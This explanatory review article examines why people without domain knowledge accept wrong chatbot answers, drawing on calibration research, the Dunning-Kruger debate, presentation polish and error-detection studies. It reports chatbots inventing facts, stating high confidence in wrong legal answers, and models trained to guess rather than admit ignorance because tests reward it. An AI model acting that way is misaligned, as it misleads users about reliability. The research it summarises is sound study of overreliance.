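# Why users misjudge wrong AI answers: limited knowledge, self-assessment and polished presentation

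## The problem and the measures used to study it

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People often ask these chatbots about subjects they know little about, where help is most useful but wrong answers are hardest to notice. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether people believe these wrong answers, how well people think they have done with the AI's help, and which features of an answer, apart from its content, sway them.

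Suppose a homeowner's circuit breaker keeps tripping, and she asks a chatbot how to stop it. The chatbot replies with a short explanation and four numbered steps for replacing the 15-amp breaker with a 20-amp one. This is bad advice because a breaker should cut the current before the wires in the wall get dangerously hot, and wires meant for 15 amps can overheat without tripping a 20-amp breaker. She knows nothing about wiring and the steps are clear, so she follows them. The tripping stops, and she feels she handled the problem well.

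She has believed a false answer and overrated her own performance, since she would give her repair high marks. She also cannot tell this answer from a good one, though a single answer is not enough to show that. Suppose she asks ten such questions over a year, gets nine good answers and believes all ten. Her trust in the chatbot is roughly deserved, and if she guesses that nine of her ten repairs are sound, she has judged her own performance exactly right. She still does not know which repair is dangerous. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, makes a similar distinction for finished work: two people can produce identical output with an AI's help and differ greatly in their ability to find a mistake in it.

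An LLM's wrong answers can read as well as its right ones because of how it learns. Training fits a model to a huge body of text, in which spelling and grammar follow recurring patterns. Arbitrary facts follow no such patterns, so a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most tests of LLMs give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so models score higher by guessing. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all well formed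 and all wrong.

### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

In most of this research, participants give each answer and then state the probability that it is right. The researchers compare these probabilities with the results. Calibration is how closely the two match. A well-calibrated person is right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident.

A common score for this is the expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used. It sorts the ratings into bands of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, with fuller bands counting for more:

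$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a band, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in it and $N$ is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. Too little confidence raises a person's score as much as too much confidence does.

Confidence ratings can measure trust in the AI's answer or confidence in one's own work. Steyvers and colleagues measured trust by asking people how likely the LLM's answer was to be right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, measured people's confidence in their own work. They gave people ChatGPT to help with 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test, then asked after each problem how sure they were of the response they had submitted. Both ratings use the same arithmetic, but findings about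 trust in the AI should not be treated as findings about self-assessment.

Researchers have also used the word "overconfidence" for different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a student who got three items right on a ten-item quiz thinks he got five. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that low scorers overestimate their performance in this way more than high scorers do. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is correct. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain a figure such as the length of the Nile, fewer than half of the ranges do.

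These errors can run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how they did, and know even less about how others did, so they rely on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is hard and everyone in the class scores 2. She senses that it went badly and guesses 3 for herself. She knows less about how the others did, so she guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her score and underplaced herself. A survey in which AI users rank themselves above other people is therefore weak evidence that they overestimate their scores, and evidence that they overestimate their scores is weak evidence that they rank themselves above others.

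Item-by-item confidence ratings cannot separate overestimating one's score from being too certain of each answer. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer and right on 60% of them has done both. Roughly three-quarters of the overestimation studies in Moore and Healy's survey relied on ratings like these. Asking people at the end how many items they got right reduces the problem. Fernandes and colleagues used both measures and found from the end-of-test question that AI users overestimated their scores, guessing 16.5 out of 20 when they had got 13.

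### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A person's average confidence can match their accuracy even if they are confident in their wrong answers and doubtful of their right ones. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Its usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that the person rated every right answer higher than every wrong one.

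Two invented users, Anna and Ben, worked through a quiz with a chatbot and submitted the same ten answers, six of which are right. The last two columns show how confident each user is, in per cent, that each answer is right.

| Answer | Correct? | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 98 | 58 |
| 2 | Right | 95 | 80 |
| 3 | Wrong | 84 | 66 |
| 4 | Right | 97 | 40 |
| 5 | Wrong | 72 | 45 |
| 6 | Right | 92 | 70 |
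| 7 | Right | 86 | 50 |
| 8 | Wrong | 90 | 75 |
| 9 | Right | 94 | 62 |
| 10 | Wrong | 82 | 54 |
| Average | 60% right | 89 | 60 |

Anna is overconfident by 29 points. But her six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and she rated the right answer higher in 23 of them (the exception is answer 7 against answer 8). Her AUC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96. Ben's average confidence matches his accuracy exactly, but his ratings are useless for finding his mistakes because he rated the right answer higher in only 12 of the 24 pairs, for an AUC of 0.5.

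Suppose Anna and Ben each have time to double-check four answers and pick the four they are least sure of. Anna catches three of her four errors. Ben catches two, compared with an average of 1.6 if he picked at random.

Anna's fault is also easier to repair than Ben's. Subtracting 29 points from each of her ratings would correct her average, but no such shift would help Ben. The subtraction would leave Anna's AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* treats being unaffected by such shifts as a property that any measure of metacognitive ability should have, since people are free to use either the high or the low end of a confidence scale.

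(Ben is not perfectly calibrated either. Three of the five answers he rated below 60% were right, and so were three of the five he rated above it. He is underconfident at the bottom of his range and overconfident at the top, and with those two bands his calibration error is about 11 points. Someone who rated all ten answers at 60% would have a calibration error of zero and still could not tell them apart.)

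Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that a single self-rating cannot separate metacognitive bias, the tendency to rate oneself too high or too low, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. A person who is reluctant to give herself low marks and a person who cannot see her mistakes may report the same inflated score.

In experiments, real people score more like Ben than Anna on this measure. Fernandes and colleagues found a mean AUC of 0.62 for participants' confidence in their own AI-assisted answers. Steyvers and colleagues found 0.59 to 0.60 for people judging whether an LLM's answer was right from the explanation that came with it. The probabilities that the LLMs themselves assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which the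 explanations did not convey. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a similar problem. Its participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's correct responses at 3.78 on average and its incorrect ones at 3.63.

AUC depends on how well people do the task, which complicates comparisons between people with and without AI, because AI help changes how many answers people get right. The same person will look more sensitive on an easy task than on a hard one. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. She gets some right by luck, but she can't tell which, however good her self-knowledge is. One remedy is what Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency, a ratio that compares a person's confidence ratings with those of an ideal rater at the same level of performance. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence available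 for the decision was lost when the person rated their confidence.

### The components of polish

Polish is any feature of an answer's presentation that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. Its main components are fluent wording, length, layout, expressed certainty, citations and a finished look, such as that of a formatted report or a working program. Citations count as polish when they reassure users by their mere presence, rather than serving as evidence that somebody follows up. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) worry about users "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability", and note that LLMs can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact.

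People say they judge what they read partly by its presentation. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 96% of participants said they had judged posts by their content, but 79% also cited writing style, 61% formatting, half links, and 26% length. These self-reports may not match what actually influences people, which takes an experiment to find out.

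An experiment has to vary the components of polished presentation separately, because ordinary chatbot output tends to combine them. A longer answer usually has more headings, facts and references, and any of these differences, including length, could be why readers believe it more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied the warmth of an assistant's tone and whether it fitted its answers to the user's context, but these changes also altered the answers' length and readability. When the analysis controlled for either length or readability, the persuasive effect of fitting answers to the user was no longer statistically significant, so the results don't show which of these features persuaded people.

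A factorial design, which tests every level of one feature with every level of another, is better at separating their effects. Steyvers and colleagues wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three degrees of expressed certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure") with three lengths. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) combined two levels of detail with three of confidence and showed every participant all six combinations. Even these designs don't separate some features. "Detail" in the 2025 experiment meant citations, key facts and statistics together, and the shortest replies in the Steyvers study, about nine words long, also left out the reasons.

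Studies also need to include both right and wrong answers. If adding headings and references raised readers' belief in both kinds by ten points, readers would trust the answers more but be no better or worse at telling them apart. Researchers would conclude that layout makes people gullible if they tested only wrong answers, and that it helps people accept the truth if they tested only right ones.

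### Overreliance and underreliance

Beliefs and ratings matter mostly because they affect what people do. Overreliance is following AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The homeowner overrelied when she changed the breaker. She would have underrelied if the chatbot had correctly told her to leave the breaker alone and call an electrician, and she had ignored that advice.

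Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two don't always match. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or effort. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of them with novices, that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice. They argue that trust questionnaires cannot replace such measurements. Counting how often people agree with the AI is also inadequate. A person who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without exercising any judgement, and a person who agrees with the AI may already have held the same view. Most of the experiments therefore had people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

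In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the same group of people without specialist knowledge both accepted wrong LLM answers and rejected right ones. Participants gave the same answer as the LLM 82% of the time, although the LLMs were right on only about half of the questions. When participants overrode the LLM, its answer had been right 39% of the time, and their own answers were right 33% of the time.

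## How well people's self-assessment tracks their competence

The homeowner accepted the bad advice because she knew little about wiring, and she judged her repair with the same limited knowledge. Psychologists studied people in her position long before chatbots existed, usually by giving them a test and asking how well they thought they had done. In the best-known of these experiments, which gave the Dunning-Kruger effect its name, Kruger and Dunning (1999, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*) tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar. They found that the students who did worst had little idea how badly they had done.

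### The 1999 experiments

In the first of their four studies, Kruger and Dunning had 65 students rate how funny 30 jokes were, and scored them by how well their ratings matched those of professional comedians. In the second, 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the US law school admission test, similar to those Fernandes and colleagues later gave to people using ChatGPT. In the third, 84 students took a 20-question grammar test, and in the fourth, 140 students attempted ten card puzzles. Afterwards the students ranked themselves against other students on a percentile scale, where 50 is average and 99 is the top. In the last three studies they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

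The researchers then sorted the students into quarters by score. Over the four studies, the bottom quarter stood on average at the 12th percentile and placed themselves at the 62nd. These are the results for the three tests on which students estimated their scores:

| Test | Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (out of 20) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
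| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (out of 20) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (out of 10) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | about 9 |

On every test in the table, the bottom quarter ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves. Their guesses of their raw scores were also lower, except in logical reasoning, where the bottom quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0, a trivial difference between groups of 11 and 13 people. This contradicts the popular version of the finding, in which the least competent people are the most confident and think themselves better than the experts. The low scorers were the most *over*confident, meaning that their estimates were furthest above their actual results.

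The low scorers were Cornell undergraduates who had done worse than their fellow students on one test, and Kruger and Dunning did not claim that these students would be incompetent at anything else. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said his biggest regret is that people use the Dunning-Kruger effect as an insult.

The gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles is overplacement, in Moore and Healy's terms, because the students were comparing themselves with others. They were better at guessing their raw scores. Students who took the logical reasoning test placed themselves on average at the 61st percentile, 11 points too high, but their average guess of 13.3 right answers was close to the true figure of 12.9. But the bottom quarter overestimated their raw scores on all three tests, by about four to five questions.

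### The dual burden

Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by arguing that, for many tasks, doing the work and judging it take the same skill. A student who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong when she rereads the sentence. They call this a dual burden, because her ignorance both causes the mistake and hides it. People generally give the answer that seems best to them, so they take a mistake they can't see for a right answer.

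To test this, the researchers invited the bottom and top quarters of the grammar students back a few weeks later and had them mark five other students' tests. Marks from the top quarter correlated with the true scores at 0.66, compared with only 0.37 for marks from the bottom quarter. After seeing the other tests, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own percentile rank but kept their raw score estimates the same. They had apparently known how well they did but assumed that everyone else did well too. The bottom quarter did not lower their estimates, even though they had seen better work than their own.

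The card puzzles provided a more direct test. In one, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the student must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Turning over the 7 is tempting but can't test the rule, because a 7 fits it whatever is on the back.

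After the test, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of the students a ten-minute lesson on such problems and the other half an unrelated task. All the students then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who took the lesson correctly judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't. The trained students' average estimate of their own score fell from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students' estimate rose from 5.8 to 6.3.

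Because students were randomly assigned to receive the lesson, this is good evidence that knowledge lets people find their own mistakes. However, the puzzles are unusually well suited to showing this because they all test the same kind of reasoning. A student who learns it can see at once that one wrong method affected the whole set. Ten minutes of grammar lessons would be unlikely to help as much if someone's mistakes involved a dozen different rules.

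The dual burden also has limits that its authors acknowledged. A bad golfer can see the ball land in the trees, and a basketball coach may understand the game perfectly and still be unable to dunk, because in sport the skill of playing is separate from the skill of judging. People also need to know enough to come up with an answer at all. Few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs, Kruger and Dunning observed, because they have no idea where to begin. (An LLM weakens that safeguard by giving anyone who asks a translation.)

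### How the pattern can arise without a special deficit

A rival explanation, from Krueger and Mueller (2002), combines just two effects: people's tendency to think they are better than average, and regression to the mean. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2021) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors thought they were better than average. Regression to the mean occurs when two measurements are only loosely related, so that people at the extreme of one tend to be less extreme on the other. The sons of very tall fathers, for instance, are tall but on average shorter than their fathers. Likewise, people with very low scores tend to give estimates of their own performance that are less extreme than their scores.

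Suppose everyone, good or bad, estimates their standing by the same rule:

$$\text{estimated percentile}=65+0.3\times(\text{actual percentile}-50)$$

An exactly average person guesses 65, which is the better-than-average bias. The 0.3 means that a person who really stands ten points higher than another guesses only three points higher. The rule gives these averages:

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
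|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 53.75 | +41.25 |
| Second | 37.5 | 61.25 | +23.75 |
| Third | 62.5 | 68.75 | +6.25 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76.25 | −11.25 |

The bottom quarter guess about 54 and the top quarter about 76, close to the 53 and 79 that real students guessed on the card puzzles. The rule produces this pattern without making low scorers worse judges of themselves than anyone else.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection. They replied that regression alone should produce equal errors in the top and bottom quarters, but their bottom quarter erred nearly four times as much as the top. In the example, the bottom quarter's error is 3.7 times the top quarter's. Regression alone would make the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by about 26 points and the top quarter underestimate themselves by about the same amount. The general bias adds 15 points to every estimate, which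 increases the bottom quarter's error and reduces the top quarter's.

A chart that groups people into quarters by score looks much the same whether or not low scorers judge themselves as well as high scorers do, so it can't show which is true. The rule also implies that everyone knows little about how they did, since their guesses move by three points when they should move by ten.

Weak students tend to overestimate their marks and strong students to underestimate theirs, which Magnus and Peresetsky attribute to the fact that marks stop at 0 and 100. A student who deserves 97 can guess at most three points too high but can easily guess ten too low, and the reverse holds at the bottom. Halfway through a statistics exam, they asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their marks, offering a bonus mark for coming within three points. They then modelled each prediction as the student's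 real mark plus random noise, cut off near the ends of the scale. The model reproduced the pattern, and they concluded that the effect does not reflect human nature.

Their own estimates give some reason for doubt. When they estimated the noise from the individual predictions, its standard deviation was about 13 points, and the resulting curve fitted poorly at the higher marks. They got a close fit when they instead chose the noise to match the average curve, but this required a standard deviation of about 30 points. With a standard deviation of 13, a student with a roughly average mark of 40 would reach the lower limit of the scale in about one in a thousand predictions. The limits of the scale can therefore explain little about students in the middle of it.

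### Luck in the test scores

Luck also distorts the results. Suppose two equally good students would each normally score 10 out of 20 on a test, and both guess that they got 10. One meets several unfamiliar questions and scores 7, while the other scores 13. A researcher who sorts them by score will put the first among the weak students, where she appears to overestimate herself, and the second among the strong ones, where he appears to underestimate himself.

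The remedy is to use one test to sort people and another to measure their errors. *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (Dunning, 2022) cites a 2017 study in which Feld and colleagues asked economics students to estimate their performance on an exam, but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses. The effect shrank somewhat but did not disappear. Dunning adds that he and his colleagues have also corrected for unreliable scores directly, with the same outcome. These results address the objection about luck, but not the worked example, which produces the pattern from scores that involve no luck.

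Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability. Overconfidence leads to bad decisions, but these harm able people less, so it is a fairly reliable sign of ability. The theory implies that the most able people should be the most overconfident. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, the two researchers found this pattern when they re-analysed data from thousands of participants in replication studies, using a model that allows for randomness in both people's scores and their estimates of them.

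Simple arithmetic shows what such a reversal requires. Overestimation grows with ability only if estimates rise faster than ability does, so the 0.3 in the worked example would have to be more than 1. A textbook correction for luck divides this slope by the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. With a reliability of 0.7, a slope of 0.3 becomes 0.43, and low scorers still overestimate most. A slope of 0.8 becomes 1.14, and the order flips. So luck could plausibly reverse a mild version of the pattern but not one as strong as in the example, unless the test were very unreliable. (The model that Dawson and de Meza used does more than this, because it also handles randomness in the estimates.)

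They predicted this finding from their own theory, and it conflicts with the corrected results that Dunning reports, so a re-analysis by someone with no stake in the theory would be valuable. The finding also concerns only how much people overestimate themselves. In the earlier example, Anna was far more overconfident than Ben but also far better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones. High performers could likewise be the most overconfident and still be the best at finding their own mistakes.

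### Whether low scorers are worse judges of their answers

If everyone estimates their ability by the same rule and with the same amount of error, a plot of estimates against scores should follow a straight line with points scattered evenly around it. If low scorers have a special deficit in judging themselves, the points at the low end should scatter more widely, or the line should bend. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) tested for both signs. In the study, 929 members of the public rated their own intelligence and took a test of reasoning with visual patterns. The scatter did not differ significantly between low and high scorers.

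In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected that Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted self-ratings into IQ points in equal steps, even though IQ scores cluster around the average. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reported a re-analysis using Hiller's preferred conversion and again found no Dunning-Kruger effect. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?* (2022), another study of self-estimated intelligence, found the effect when it compared quarters of the sample, but not when it tested for uneven scatter or a curve in the relationship between self-estimated and measured intelligence.

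These results matter less than they might seem to for someone checking an answer, because rating your own intelligence is a different task from guessing your score on a test you have just finished. People may rate their intelligence from a settled opinion of themselves. The relationship could also curve too slightly for a sample of 929 to show it. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, ran simulations based on pilot data to see how many people they would need to test the same question. With 4,000 participants, the simulated studies favoured a deficit among low scorers 82% to 85% of the time.

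Jansen and colleagues assumed, much as Moore and Healy had, that people combine their impressions of how they did with what they expected beforehand. The core of the model is the probability that a person believes they got a question right:

$$P(\text{believes correct})=(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}+\epsilon\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta-\beta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's ability as they see it, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question, and $\epsilon$ is the chance that they are mistaken about whether their answer was right. The first term covers right answers they recognise as right, and the second covers wrong answers they take to be right. The full model also allows for lucky guesses. If $\epsilon$ is 0, they always know whether they were right. If it is 0.5, the formula gives one half regardless of their ability, so their impressions are uninformative and they rely on what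 they expected.

The model yields two competing accounts. In one, $\epsilon$ is the same for everybody, and low scorers overestimate themselves only because prior expectations pull their estimates up. In the other, the dual-burden account, $\epsilon$ is higher for people with lower scores. Jansen and colleagues compared the two using the original logic and grammar questions, as closely as they could recover them. About 3,500 people took each test online. The dual-burden account fitted the data better on both tests, by a margin far too large to be due to chance.

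The deficit was small, however. On the grammar test, the best-fitting $\epsilon$ fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. On the logic test, it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. By this estimate, even the best scorers misjudge roughly a third of their answers. Allowing for the deficit reduced the model's squared error by only 1% on grammar and 1.6% on logic, although much of the error comes from variation between people with the same score, which neither version of the model was designed to predict. When the researchers plotted the results by quartile, as earlier studies had done, the versions with and without the deficit were hard to tell apart.

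They also inferred $\epsilon$ from participants' estimates of their total scores, without asking about individual answers. They note that other kinds of insensitivity to evidence, such as holding too firmly to one's prior opinion, would have similar effects. *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2018), which used an earlier version of their model, found only weak support for any link between performance and metacognitive ability.

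In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien, 2026), 383 undergraduates took a 20-question English test and judged each of their answers. The low performers were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike. The dual burden predicts this pattern, but guessing may explain some of it, since weak students get more of their right answers by luck.

### Whether poor insight causes the overestimation

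Low scorers could be worse at spotting their mistakes and yet overestimate themselves for some other reason. McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Wise Up* with simple tasks, such as pointing at a dot or remembering where it had been. They measured each person's skill in a separate round to remove the effect of luck. The less skilled participants overestimated themselves more and had less insight into how well each attempt had gone. But the researchers estimated that this lack of insight contributed little or nothing to the overestimation.

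In a second study, *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues used puzzles closer to the original logic tests. They asked 151 students and graduates to choose which of two shapes completed a pattern. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill. On 90 others, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated how they had done overall.

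Poor performers' confidence ratings separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well than good performers' ratings did. Their metacognitive efficiency was no lower, though, which means they had less information but used it just as well. They were also less confident than good performers, as they should have been. Their overestimation again came overwhelmingly from their low scores.

Differences in scores alone can produce overestimation. In the extreme case where everybody guesses 70%, a person who scored 55% has overestimated by 15 points and a person who scored 85% has underestimated by 15. The two differ only in their scores. A defender of the dual burden could reply that the first person would have guessed lower if he had been able to see his mistakes. He would have, but the second person would also have guessed higher if she had known how few mistakes she had made. Both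 failed to judge how well they had done, although only the low scorer's error looks like arrogance.

McIntosh and colleagues conclude that they have refuted the dual-burden account, and for pattern puzzles they have a strong case that it doesn't explain the overestimation. But someone who can't find a pattern may well realise they are guessing, and people get no such warning with other kinds of ignorance. Dunning describes an experiment that asked people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but people who think the money grows by £5 every year say £200 and are quite sure of it. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Dunning has found that overestimation is greatest where people hold a systematic misconception like this, and he told McGill University for its article *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021) that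 the effect has more to do with being misinformed than uninformed.

Another of his examples concerns a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, three realised it at the time. The others may just have been optimistic, since most students probably expect to pass. But after watching themselves on video, 19 of the 36 still did not recognise that they had failed. Optimism is a less likely explanation for this result, because they had the evidence in front of them and apparently did not know what to look for.

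### How much a self-estimate is worth

The correlations between self-estimates and results, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, are mostly low. Kruger and Dunning found correlations of 0.39 for the jokes, 0.05 to 0.19 for logical reasoning and 0.38 to 0.50 for the card puzzles. On the grammar test, the correlation was 0.54 for students' guesses of their raw scores, the highest in the paper, but only 0.14 for their opinions of their general grammatical ability. Even a correlation of 0.54 explains only about 30% of the variation in scores. People's guesses about a test they have just taken are therefore some guide to how they did, but their opinions of their general ability are a much poorer one.

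Regular feedback doesn't necessarily make people's self-assessment accurate. Chess players get clear feedback from a numerical rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Heck and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 of them, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports that they overestimated their strength by 89 rating points on average. The lowest-rated players' estimates were the least accurate.

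Dunning points out that such misjudgements are real even if they have a statistical explanation. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or worse on their final exam had expected, on average, a B−, an overestimate that could put their patients at risk.

These papers disagree less about low performers' information than their titles suggest. McIntosh and colleagues found that poor performers have less information about which of their answers are wrong, and the better-fitting model of Jansen and colleagues implies the same. It is still unclear how much of the overestimation this lack of information explains, and whether it explains more when people hold confident misconceptions than when they know they are guessing. All these studies had people judge work they had done unaided, and the usual pattern disappeared when Fernandes and colleagues let people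 use ChatGPT.

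## Why users without domain knowledge miss errors in plausible answers

In Kruger and Dunning's grammar experiment, weak students were worse than strong ones at marking other people's tests. Someone reading a chatbot's answer has much the same task. She must use whatever she knows about the subject to judge work she didn't do, often without knowing whether it contains a mistake.

### The steps of catching an error

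To catch a wrong answer, a user needs some independent idea of what a right one would look like. She has to notice that the chatbot's answer conflicts with that idea, decide that the conflict matters, and know how to find out which is right. Without domain knowledge, she can fail at any of these steps.

An electrician knows that a breaker has to suit the wire it protects, so advice to replace a 15-amp breaker with a 20-amp one alarms him. A homeowner who doesn't know this has no reason to question the advice, and would have found a 25-amp breaker just as reasonable.

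Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to help people learn introductory statistics and programmed it to make factual errors. The 177 participants also had an online textbook, access to search engines, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small bonus for reporting them. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they still had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some of them checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That habit saves an experienced person time, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with a false reply, or may hold a misconception that conflicts with a true one.

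Some participants may have noticed errors without pressing the button, but many seem to have believed what they read. Those who encountered errors got only 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The design was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Scores fell further among people who knew less about the subject beforehand.

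People can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions without noticing the error. When the researchers instead asked whether a statement was true and put the false name at its start, the figure fell to 26.5%. An expert skimming an answer about her own subject could miss a wrong name in the same way. She would probably recognise the mistake if someone pointed to the name, whereas a novice would not.

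Users without domain knowledge may notice a discrepancy but think it trivial. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary of a patient's records described the narrowing of a heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". A physician knows that this error could lead to the wrong treatment, but a relative comparing the summary with the records might think the two words meant roughly the same thing.

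Even people who notice the same fault can disagree about how much it matters. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots. When one chatbot planned a journey to a meeting without giving a train timetable, two evaluators remarked on the gap, but one gave the answer the lowest possible score for relevance and the other a middling score. The third made no comment and gave it full marks.

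The last step, checking, can itself take expertise. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 scenarios in Indian contract law. One concerned whether a 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in late 2024, which left the question open. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence at 10 out of 10. A student who looked up the 2022 ruling would find a real Supreme Court judgment and might well stop there. She would not think to look for a recall unless she knew that the court can recall its judgments.

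Another error from the same test was much easier to check. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for putting a breach of contract right, and anyone who opened the amended Act would find that it requires at least 30 days' written notice. The chatbots' own confidence ratings were little help in telling which answers needed checking. They averaged between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10, although the chatbots got only five to seven of the ten amendment cases right. (The researchers had told them to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised these ratings.)

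John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified the citations an AI gave them. Students who had repeatedly found non-existent cases averaged 4.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for those who said they had never seen one. The researchers suggest that finding fake cases may teach students to check. But students usually discover that a case is fake by looking it up, so those who check more will find more fakes. Some of the 21% who said they had never seen a fake may have read several without knowing. The survey only asked about habits, so it can't show how many errors the students would catch.

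### Why omissions are harder to notice

Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because the reader has no claim to check and must think of the missing item herself. Suppose a chatbot gives a homeowner accurate steps for replacing a breaker but leaves out turning off the main power. She could look up every step, confirm that each is correct, and still be in danger.

*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, also points out that clinicians who edit AI-written notes can correct errors on the page but have to recognise what is missing. In the evaluation of chart summaries, 10 physicians gave 147 sets of comments and reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. There were probably more omissions than they reported, since they could only report the gaps they noticed.

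Some omissions are hard to notice without knowing how several facts fit together. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* warns of AI notes that miss a link between two of a patient's conditions, or an interaction between medicines. Another of its examples is a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient who doesn't reliably stick to treatment. The patient should return after three months because poor adherence raises the risk, but six months would sound sensible to a reader who didn't know that.

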